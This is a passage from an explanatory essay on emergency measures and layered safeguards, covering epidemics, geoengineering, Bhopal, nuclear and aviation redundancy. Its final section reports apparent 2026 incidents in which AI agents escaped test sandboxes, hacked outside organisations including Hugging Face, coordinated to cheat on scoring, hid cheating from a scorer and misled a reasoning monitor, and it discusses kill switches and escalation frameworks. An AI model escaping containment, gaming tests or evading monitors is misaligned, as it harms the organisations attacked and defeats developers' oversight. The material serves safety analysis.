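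The harm a measure does and how easily it can be undone therefore matter as much as speed in deciding what to automate. A measure can safely start automatically if people can undo its effects within minutes, as with a short pause in trading. A measure that destroys something should normally need someone's consent. Between these extremes, designers can let the measure start automatically after a few minutes unless an authorised person cancels it. This gives people time to catch an obvious error but, unlike a requirement for consent, does not let a broken telephone block the measure.

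### Ending a measure without a relapse

Officials who have started an emergency measure have to decide repeatedly whether to continue. What they have already spent is irrelevant. Suppose another month costs K, a relapse would cost R, and the extra month lowers the probability of a relapse from q to q′. The month is worthwhile if

K < (q − q′)R

If another month of the measure does 20 units of harm, a relapse does 300, and the month lowers the probability of relapse from 40% to 30%, then continuing is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm from relapse by 30. If the probability would still be 40% at the end of the month, the measure only postpones the relapse, so a high risk of relapse is not enough reason to continue.

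Shrinking the process gains less time than people may expect. The epidemic in the earlier example halves every two weeks under lockdown and doubles every 3.4 days without it, so eight weeks of lockdown reduce it to a sixteenth of its size. If everyone then returns to their earlier behaviour, four doublings bring it back to its original size in less than two weeks.

To avoid this, officials have to use the time to remove the cause, as administrators do when they patch computers before reconnecting them, or to reduce the process to a size that milder measures can handle. A health department that cannot trace the contacts of 10,000 patients may be able to trace those of 100. Officials can test whether the milder measures are strong enough by relaxing one restriction at a time and waiting to see the effect.

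### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Officials have an incentive to continue a measure for too long, because they get the blame for a relapse if they end it too early but can always say that it is still preventing one if they keep it. Emergency measures also give governments powers they may want to keep. Ackerman (2004) points out in *The Emergency Constitution* that Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Its parliament can extend the emergency by a simple majority for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions.

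Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, was writing about powers to detain suspects after a terrorist attack. He proposed that a government should be able to act alone only until the legislature can meet and vote, which should take no more than a week if it is in session and two weeks if not. After that, each extension would need a larger majority:

| Period | Support needed in the legislature |
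|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than 50% |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

From about the seventh month, just over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to make the government use its powers carefully from the start, because it will need the opposition's votes later. The rule also makes it easier for a legislator who voted for the emergency straight after the attack to oppose an extension six months later without seeming weak on terrorism.

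Ackerman took the idea of political checks from the Roman Republic. Its two chief magistrates, the consuls, could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but neither could choose himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. Rome had about 90 dictators over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none broke the time limit.

The scheme depends on enough legislators being willing to vote against an extension. Ackerman cites a scorecard by the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for individual rights. In the Congress that passed the main anti-terrorism law after the 11 September 2001 attacks, 115 members of the House of Representatives had sided with the group on at least 80% of the issues it scored. They made up about 26% of the House, enough to block an extension at the last stage, though they might have voted differently during a real emergency.

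In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) regard Ackerman's proposal as the most ambitious of many attempts to reconcile two seemingly incompatible aims, letting a government do what an emergency seems to demand and leaving the constitution undistorted. They note that it assumes attacks like that of 11 September will recur often. If real emergencies are rare, a government may have more chances to misuse a ready-made emergency procedure than occasions to need it. Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggested that officials should instead break the law openly in a crisis and ask the public to approve afterwards. Ackerman replied that governments that learn to treat lawlessness as a virtue may not stop.

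For runaway processes in general, a bigger problem is that Ackerman's required majorities rise over time, regardless of the danger. In an epidemic lasting two years, a fifth of a legislature could eventually end the restrictions even while cases were doubling. Ackerman accepts a similar limit, saying that his plan suits occasional attacks better than years of continuous violence. A rule for epidemics could require the larger majorities only while cases are below an agreed level. That rule would need a reliable case count that the government could not manipulate.

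### Solar geoengineering and termination shock

Some measures are dangerous to stop even when everyone wants to. Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. Some researchers have argued that governments should consider it only as a last resort. It would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so if the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise towards the level they would otherwise have reached.

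Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, define a termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after such a programme ends. It requires three conditions:

- **A large cooling effect.** About half of the eventual warming would come within a decade. If the most that people will accept is 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade, they could abruptly stop a programme that cools the planet by up to about 0.4 °C.
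- **A sudden end.** At the same limit of 0.2 °C per decade, operators would need 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling.
- **A long interruption.** About 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and more than half after eight months. The oceans also warm slowly, so operators would have some months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. If they used a method that brightens clouds near the surface instead, they would have only weeks, because those particles last for days.

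Most earlier studies had simulated a very large programme ending instantly and permanently, without asking how likely that was. Parker and Irvine asked what could cause it. Strong cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so terrorists would find it hard to destroy most of them. A cyberattack might disable them all at once, but operators could use the following months to repair the fleet or bring in backup aircraft. Parker and Irvine estimate that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. Several powerful countries could afford to keep it going, so no single country could end it. They conclude that a few fairly simple policies would protect the programme against everything except the most extreme catastrophes.

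Those catastrophes are still a serious concern. A war that destroyed the aircraft might also destroy the industry needed to replace them, leaving the survivors to cope with rapid warming as well. Estrada and colleagues (2026) object in *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* that such optimistic assessments overlook the speed of the warming, which could set off irreversible changes in the climate and ecosystems. In June 2026 four climate scientists, including Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, warned of the danger again in a Guardian article, *‘Termination shock’*.

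Parker and Irvine argue mainly that a shock is unlikely, while Estrada and colleagues argue that it could be worse than economists have assumed. Both could be right, and a small chance of irreversible damage can still be a large risk. Parker and Irvine's figures suggest that governments could limit this risk by keeping the cooling below a few tenths of a degree, because they could then stop at any time without causing a shock. Above that level, they would be committing their successors to decades of spraying, so they should consider the burden of the eventual phase-out before going further.

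## How layers combine, and how they undermine one another

Any response can fail when it is needed, however carefully people decided when to use it, so designers use several layers to contain a runaway process. How much each extra layer helps depends mainly on whether it fails for different reasons than the others.

### Multiplying failure probabilities

Chemical engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE, a 1997 workshop led to the book that set out the method in 2001. Engineers estimate how often an initiating event will occur, then multiply that frequency, f, by each layer's probability of failure on demand, P:

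accident frequency = f × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling once every ten years, and three layers could then prevent an explosion:

| Event or layer | Frequency or failure probability | Explosions per year with the layers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling | 0.1 per year | 0.1 |
| An operator answers an alarm and opens a backup water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| An automatic shutdown stops the flow of chemicals | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
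| A relief valve releases the pressure | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The result is one explosion in a million years. If the company accepts one in 100,000 years, the plant passes, though it would fail without the relief valve.

Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* points out that the multiplication is valid only if all the events are independent. Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown use the same thermometer, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that it reads too low. The two layers then fail together at least 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, and explosions become at least five times as frequent. If the cooling system's controls also use that thermometer, a single fault can start the accident and disable two of the layers meant to stop it.

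Engineers may therefore count a safeguard only if it meets four requirements, which GE's *LOPA Workflow* lists from the international standard IEC 61511. The safeguard must be independent, sharing nothing important with the initiating event or the other layers; specific, suiting the particular accident; dependable, with a known failure rate; and auditable, or open to inspection and testing.

### What a shared cause does to the product

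Let q be the probability that a layer fails when needed, and b the share of these failures that have a cause common to both layers. Two layers fail together with a probability of about

bq + ((1 − b)q)²

If q is 0.01 and b is 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if the layers failed independently. Once one layer has failed, the other has an 11% chance of failing too, instead of 1%.

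If the same shared cause disables every layer, adding more of them soon stops helping:

| Number of layers | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

A third layer reduces the risk by only 7%. Keeping two layers and halving b reduces it by 45%.

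Engineers rarely know b well because they seldom see enough shared failures to measure it. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why this matters in aviation. The US regulator requires safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Nobody can test for that directly, so engineers test components to a much lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities.

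Downer describes three accidents in which backups failed together. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat indications that all engines had failed as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft descended out of the cloud. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down when given a number too large for it to handle.

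Each accident calls for a different remedy. Routing the hydraulic lines farther apart might have left one intact, and differently written software might have kept the rocket's backup running. Neither change would have helped the 747, because the ash surrounded the whole aircraft, and pilots can only avoid such clouds.

### Spreading effort over the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a similar product for the probability p that a given risk leads to human extinction:

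p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe occurs, g is the probability that the response then fails to stop it from becoming global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Halving any factor halves p, so they recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the money available. If c is 2%, g is 50% and e is 10%, then p is 0.1%. Lowering g by ten percentage points reduces p by a fifth, while lowering c by one point halves it. They therefore advise spreading a large budget over all three layers, but not paying for a response to a large asteroid strike, where g is close to 100% and very hard to lower.

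The formula still holds when layers depend on one another, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But planners may misjudge g and e if they estimate them from ordinary emergencies. A health service that stops 99 outbreaks in 100 may do much worse in an outbreak that begins because a war has closed its laboratories.

Dependence between layers can also change how a budget should be spent. Suppose each of the two layers above has a 0.9% chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared cause disables both. Halving one layer's own chance of failure lowers the probability that both fail by only 4%, while halving the chance of the shared cause lowers it by 46%. It still makes sense to spread a large budget across the layers, but some of it has to go toward reducing shared causes of failure.

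Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers. They do discuss "risk factors", which weaken the defences against many risks even if they could not cause extinction themselves. A regional war that hinders global cooperation is one example. They also describe a smaller case, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which one disaster led to another. In 1977, a bomb at another airport diverted so many aircraft to Tenerife that they blocked the usual taxiway. Aircraft had to taxi along the runway, and two collided there.

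### Bhopal's missing safeguards

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal. The water reacted with the chemical and heated it, which sped up the reaction. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* reports that at 11 pm an operator noticed higher pressure than usual, though it was still within the tank's working range. By 12:15 am the pressure was rising rapidly, and soon afterwards the safety valve opened. The gas drifted over nearby homes and killed more than 3,800 people, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*.

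The plant had plenty of safeguards on paper. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, from a charity that supports survivors, takes a list of seven from a 1985 press conference by Union Carbide's director of health and safety. At least four of them could not do their job that night:

| Safeguard | Condition on 2 December |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep the chemical at about 0 °C | Off since June; the tank was at 15–20 °C |
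| Alarm at 11 °C | Unable to give a warning, because the tank was already warmer than that |
| Scrubber to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October |
| Flare tower to burn gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |

A fifth safeguard was a tank meant to be kept empty so that it could take contaminated material. According to the company's Indian subsidiary, quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, it contained about a tonne of substandard chemical. The other two safeguards were daily sampling and pipework for reprocessing or destroying a contaminated batch.

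These failures all stemmed from the plant's finances. The pesticide cost four times as much to make in Bhopal as in the United States, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, and the company had decided to close the plant. The plant was using up its last batch of methyl isocyanate. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that managers had cut staff, training and the maintenance of safeguards, including refrigeration.

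Managers also seem to have treated the scrubber as part of production. According to Union Carbide's report, quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, the scrubber went on standby the day after the unit that made the chemical shut down. But the danger came from the stored liquid, and about 84 tonnes of it remained in the two main tanks.

Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the water, while others have blamed workers who were washing pipes. Either way, the safeguards were supposed to cope with it. The scrubber and flare were not designed for such a large release, so they might have failed even if they had been working. Refrigeration would probably have helped more. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, so at 0 °C this one would have started at about a quarter of its speed at 20 °C. Union Carbide accepted in its report that a colder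 tank would have given people considerably more time.

The IAEA's INSAG-10 states that having several elements of defence in depth does not justify continuing to operate without one of them. The rule is necessary because each removal looks safe on its own. Suppose a plant's refrigeration, scrubber and flare each fail independently one time in ten, and any one of them could stop a release. Together they let through one release in 1,000. Without the scrubber, they let through one in 100, which a manager might accept for a few weeks. But someone who takes the flare down for repairs during those weeks may assume that the scrubber is still working, and with both out of service, one release in ten gets through.

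INSAG-10 allows operators to have fewer elements of defence in depth available when a reactor is not at power. Applying such an exception by habit is risky because a hazard can remain after production stops, as it did at Bhopal.

### Sagan's case against adding more layers

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that additional safeguards can make a system more dangerous even when everyone keeps them in service. His 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It describes how redundancy can create new ways for safeguards to fail together, lead people to shirk and encourage greater risk-taking.

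Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his example of a common failure, an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Let q be the small probability that a given engine fails during a flight, and suppose that 40% of failures destroy the whole aircraft, for instance by fire. With two or more engines, n, the probability of losing the aircraft is about

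0.4nq + (0.6q)ⁿ

A single-engine aircraft is lost with probability q. Two engines lower this to about 0.8q, but three raise it to 1.2q, because each extra engine adds a new way to destroy the others. The shared cause in the earlier formula only sets a minimum risk that extra layers can't lower.

Sagan chose the 40% figure for illustration, and the best number of engines depends heavily on it. If only one failure in 1,000 spread and q were 1%, three engines would be safest. He reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

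Much of Sagan's historical evidence comes from his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, on accidents and false alarms involving US nuclear weapons. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost all its lines to the air defence headquarters, and its bomber crews started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, confirmed by radio that nobody had attacked the radar.

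The bomber was a useful extra layer that night, but it also created a new danger. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, and the United States ended these flights the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan argued that if the plane had hit the radar station, headquarters could have lost both the radar and the bomber at once, much as in a real attack.

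Shirking affects people but not machines, because people know that somebody else is also checking. Sagan illustrated it with a model in which one guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the choice of subtraction. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the chance that at least one guard succeeds looks very different:

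| Guards | Subtracting 15 points | Multiplying by 0.85 | Multiplying by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't expect a sixth guard to make the other five useless. Guards might even be braver in a larger force. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned.

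More guards also make it more likely that one of them is an attacker. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites the failure to remove Sikh bodyguards after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists as a dramatic case of misplaced trust in loyalty. Bunn answered that a larger force can outnumber a traitor and ensure that nobody works alone in a critical post.

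Neither side had measurements. Bunn proposed getting them from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already conduct, though guards who know about a test may shirk less than usual. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but only in a simulation. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had been theoretical and that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

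Sagan's main example of risk-taking is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold might keep the first ring from sealing in time, and four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings.

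Other accounts stress pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting small deviations. These could all have contributed, but the managers' own testimony supports Sagan on the backup, which they relied on without asking whether the cold would affect it too. Sagan also claims that childproof caps on aspirin increased poisonings because parents left the bottles out. That claim is weaker, since a 2002 study by Gregory Rodgers estimated that the caps reduced child deaths from aspirin by about a third.

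### The reply from aircraft carriers

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying dangerous work that rarely goes wrong. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes how crews land aircraft on US carriers. The crew sets four engines for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. These engines control the cables that stop it. Crew members repeat the settings in two places, and as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes.

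By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. That is a very good record for a task with so many chances for error, though the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about one in 83,000 landings, at 95% confidence.

The crews' working habits also make shirking less likely. Crew members know one another's jobs, so they can recognise a mistake. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger, and is not punished if the alarm proves false.

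In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that normal accident and high reliability researchers studied different kinds of system. Redundancy works well against random failures in systems with enough slack to correct them. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere, and a junior sailor's decision can only move the operation towards safety. Redundancy does not protect against design errors. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal vibration as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and switched off the engines.

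Critics also object that the researchers chose organisations with good records, so nobody knows how many organisations with similar habits had accidents. The carriers show that Sagan's problems are avoidable, at least in stable, well-understood work. They are much weaker evidence about a new technology, where the most dangerous shared flaw may be undiscovered.

### Design rules

The calculations and the accidents suggest that layers should have their own sensors and power supplies, in separate places, and should also work on different principles where designers fear a common flaw. INSAG-10 recommends both physical separation and diversity. It gives the example that a plant needs separate fire zones so that one fire can't destroy all the equipment for the same task.

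Separate authority matters as much. At Bhopal, the same cost-cutting management was responsible for the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare. Someone with no stake in production should have to approve taking a layer out of service, and should keep a single list of every layer already out. That person also needs the power to stop the plant or have the hazardous material removed when too little protection remains.

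Engineers should not count two safeguards as separate layers if both depend on the same component or person. An alarm and a shutdown that use the same thermometer count as one layer, as do two alarms that rely on the same operator to respond. A layer that is out of service has a failure probability of 1, regardless of its design.

Technicians should test each layer on its own, because a successful test of the whole system can hide a failed backup. For example, a reactor can scram normally with one of its two breakers stuck. But testing layers separately does not reveal the components they share. To find those, technicians can cut one power supply or block one sensor in a safe setting and see how many layers stop working.

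For some failures, no independent second layer is possible. INSAG-10 gives the example of a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly rupturing. Engineers then have to prevent the rupture through better materials, wider safety margins and regular inspection of the vessel. These precautions can make a rupture very unlikely, but engineers should not multiply their failure probabilities as if each were an independent layer.

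## Containing an AI system that is out of control

AI companies also rely on layers of containment, and several of those layers failed in 2026. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks, got out of test environments at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and broke into other organisations' computers. The developers could have ended the test runs at any time, so none of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But they are the best evidence so far of how containment works when the process can look for a way out.

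### How an AI system could run away

An AI system could spread like a computer worm, by copying itself to other machines. Each copy would need computing power, which it could steal or pay for, and it could then help obtain more.

The ceiling K would probably be lower than for a worm. Slammer fitted into a single packet and ran on ordinary servers, while a leading AI model needs a lot of memory and specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. The growth rate is harder to predict, because an AI system could find better ways of obtaining computers as it went along. Suppose the first doubling takes a week and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty doublings then take

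(1 − 0.9²⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 8.8 weeks

instead of 20. Responders who assumed a constant doubling time would think they had more than twice as long as they really did.

A runaway can happen without any AI system copying itself. Many systems that react to one another, as trading programs do, could together do damage faster than people can follow, even if none of them has harm as a goal.

Unlike a worm or an epidemic, an AI system may anticipate the response. It could prepare for a shutdown before anyone orders one, whereas bacteria adapt to an antibiotic only after they are exposed to it. It could also avoid attention until it is too widespread to stop, or act sooner because it expects a shutdown, much as traders sell sooner when they expect a trading halt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* cites experiments in which models schemed, deceived people or resisted being shut down. These experiments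 show that the behaviour occurs in tests, but not how well a system would plan against a real response.

### Test environments with a way out

The main structural constraint on a potentially dangerous model is the sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet and from the developer's other computers. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems from environments that should have been sealed. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environments were misconfigured and the connection was open.

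In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

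Anthropic believes that none of these four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably true, but some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

Isolation mattered so much because the testers had removed other layers of protection. Developers switch off a model's safeguards against hacking during such tests to learn what it could do without them. The only other protection was the model's own restraint, which was unreliable. One internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident,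 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's sandboxes had an intended opening. Agents needed software packages to do their work, so an internal service supplied them. In July 2026, agents used flaws in that service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

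| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package service; a team at OpenAI notices some disallowed access around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test run, and they decide that they do not have to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails; staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it and shut it down |
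| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were involved, and it stops the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents were trying to cheat on a test that included some impossible tasks, and they suspected that Hugging Face stored solutions or scoring information. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

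METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 50 posted within a few hours of the first message. If "a few" means three to five, participation doubled roughly every 30 to 55 minutes, close to Code Red's pace. OpenAI had already started these agents for other tests, so participation could not exceed the number of agents running. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

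OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the alert of 27 June and a week after the intrusion ended. Stopping a test run does little harm and is easy to undo, so very little evidence should have been enough to justify it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

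The early July repair also fixed only part of the problem. Staff blocked the known routes and removed a shared password, but then resumed testing with agents that had been trained while the earlier message board was in use. These agents had a new message board within about a day. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. The final shutdown took several attempts. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had stopped everything based on this family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

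### When safeguards blocked the investigators

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorted its security alerts. Its staff then needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

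The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

One protective layer had therefore obstructed another, though Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own systems before an incident. Providers could also approve trusted investigators in advance, which would keep the safeguards in place for everyone else.

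### Pauses, thresholds and withheld models

After the intrusion, OpenAI slowed down in steps. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It had also found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, so it tightened isolation and increased monitoring. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

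On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company now also expects the staff on call to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its monitoring system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.

Responding within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent days preparing. At the rate agents joined the message board, their number would double once or twice in that time. An hour would be far too slow for a process like Slammer. OpenAI is working on a way to end test runs automatically if nobody answers an alert quickly.

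OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood's investigation did not assess how well safeguards worked, so it neither supports nor contradicts this claim. Anthropic's results give reason for caution. In tests on its own incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Such a monitor is not a fully independent layer, since the same argument can mislead both it and the model.

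OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Tying the restart to conditions is better than tying it to a date, but the company set the conditions itself and judged whether it had met them. Its competitors did not have to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

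In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Withholding a model from release protects the public from misuse and from the model's mistakes, but does not contain the model inside the company. The model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Testing for dangerous abilities also creates some of the risk, because developers have to let a model try dangerous things to find out whether it has crossed a threshold.

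### Reporting laws and the missing trigger

The emergency layer is the least developed. State laws in the US mainly require companies to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. A process that doubles daily grows eightfold in 72 hours and about 33,000-fold in 15 days. These reports can help governments learn from an incident and prepare for the next, but they will often arrive too late to help contain a fast-moving incident.

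*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two House members introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill cites the Hugging Face incident as an example, but its reporting requirement excludes events during structured testing, and the incident began during such testing. Developers also could not recall a model whose weights other people had already downloaded.

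*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. OpenAI has since begun to define triggers by severity for its own staff. A company could use such triggers to decide when to stop a test, but a government could not use them to decide when to disconnect someone else's data centre.

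### Circuit breakers and authorised escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University published in May 2026, proposes a structure for that decision. It separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, and the danger ends when someone breaks the connection. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it.

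For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers modelled on trading halts and reactor scrams. They start automatically and are easy to reset. If the breaker itself is damaged, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversary, he recommends a planned series of steps, with more senior officials authorising the more severe ones. Each step stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Three classes describe how much infrastructure the response affects:

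| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person has to approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI tools used against it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
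| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

Circuit breakers are politically easier to prepare, because similar devices already exist in markets, power stations and grids. Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would be catastrophic. However, he suggests that automatic measures with very high thresholds could be useful in extreme cases where people might already have lost the ability to act.

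The framework also sorts cases by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure:

| Type of case | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, slow | Weakened oversight with an easy remedy | Dependence on AI that builds up over years |
| Accidental, fast | A chain of failures among AI systems, like a flash crash | Self-reinforcing behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure |
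| Adversarial, less capable | A system that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | Many simple copies spread over many devices |
| Adversarial, highly capable | A newly escaped system that still needs identifiable computers | A system that is widely established and resists control |

A circuit breaker works much better for fast accidents than for slow ones. Dependence that builds up over years may never cross a limit suddenly enough to trip the breaker, and switching off a system that hospitals and banks can no longer work without would do great harm.

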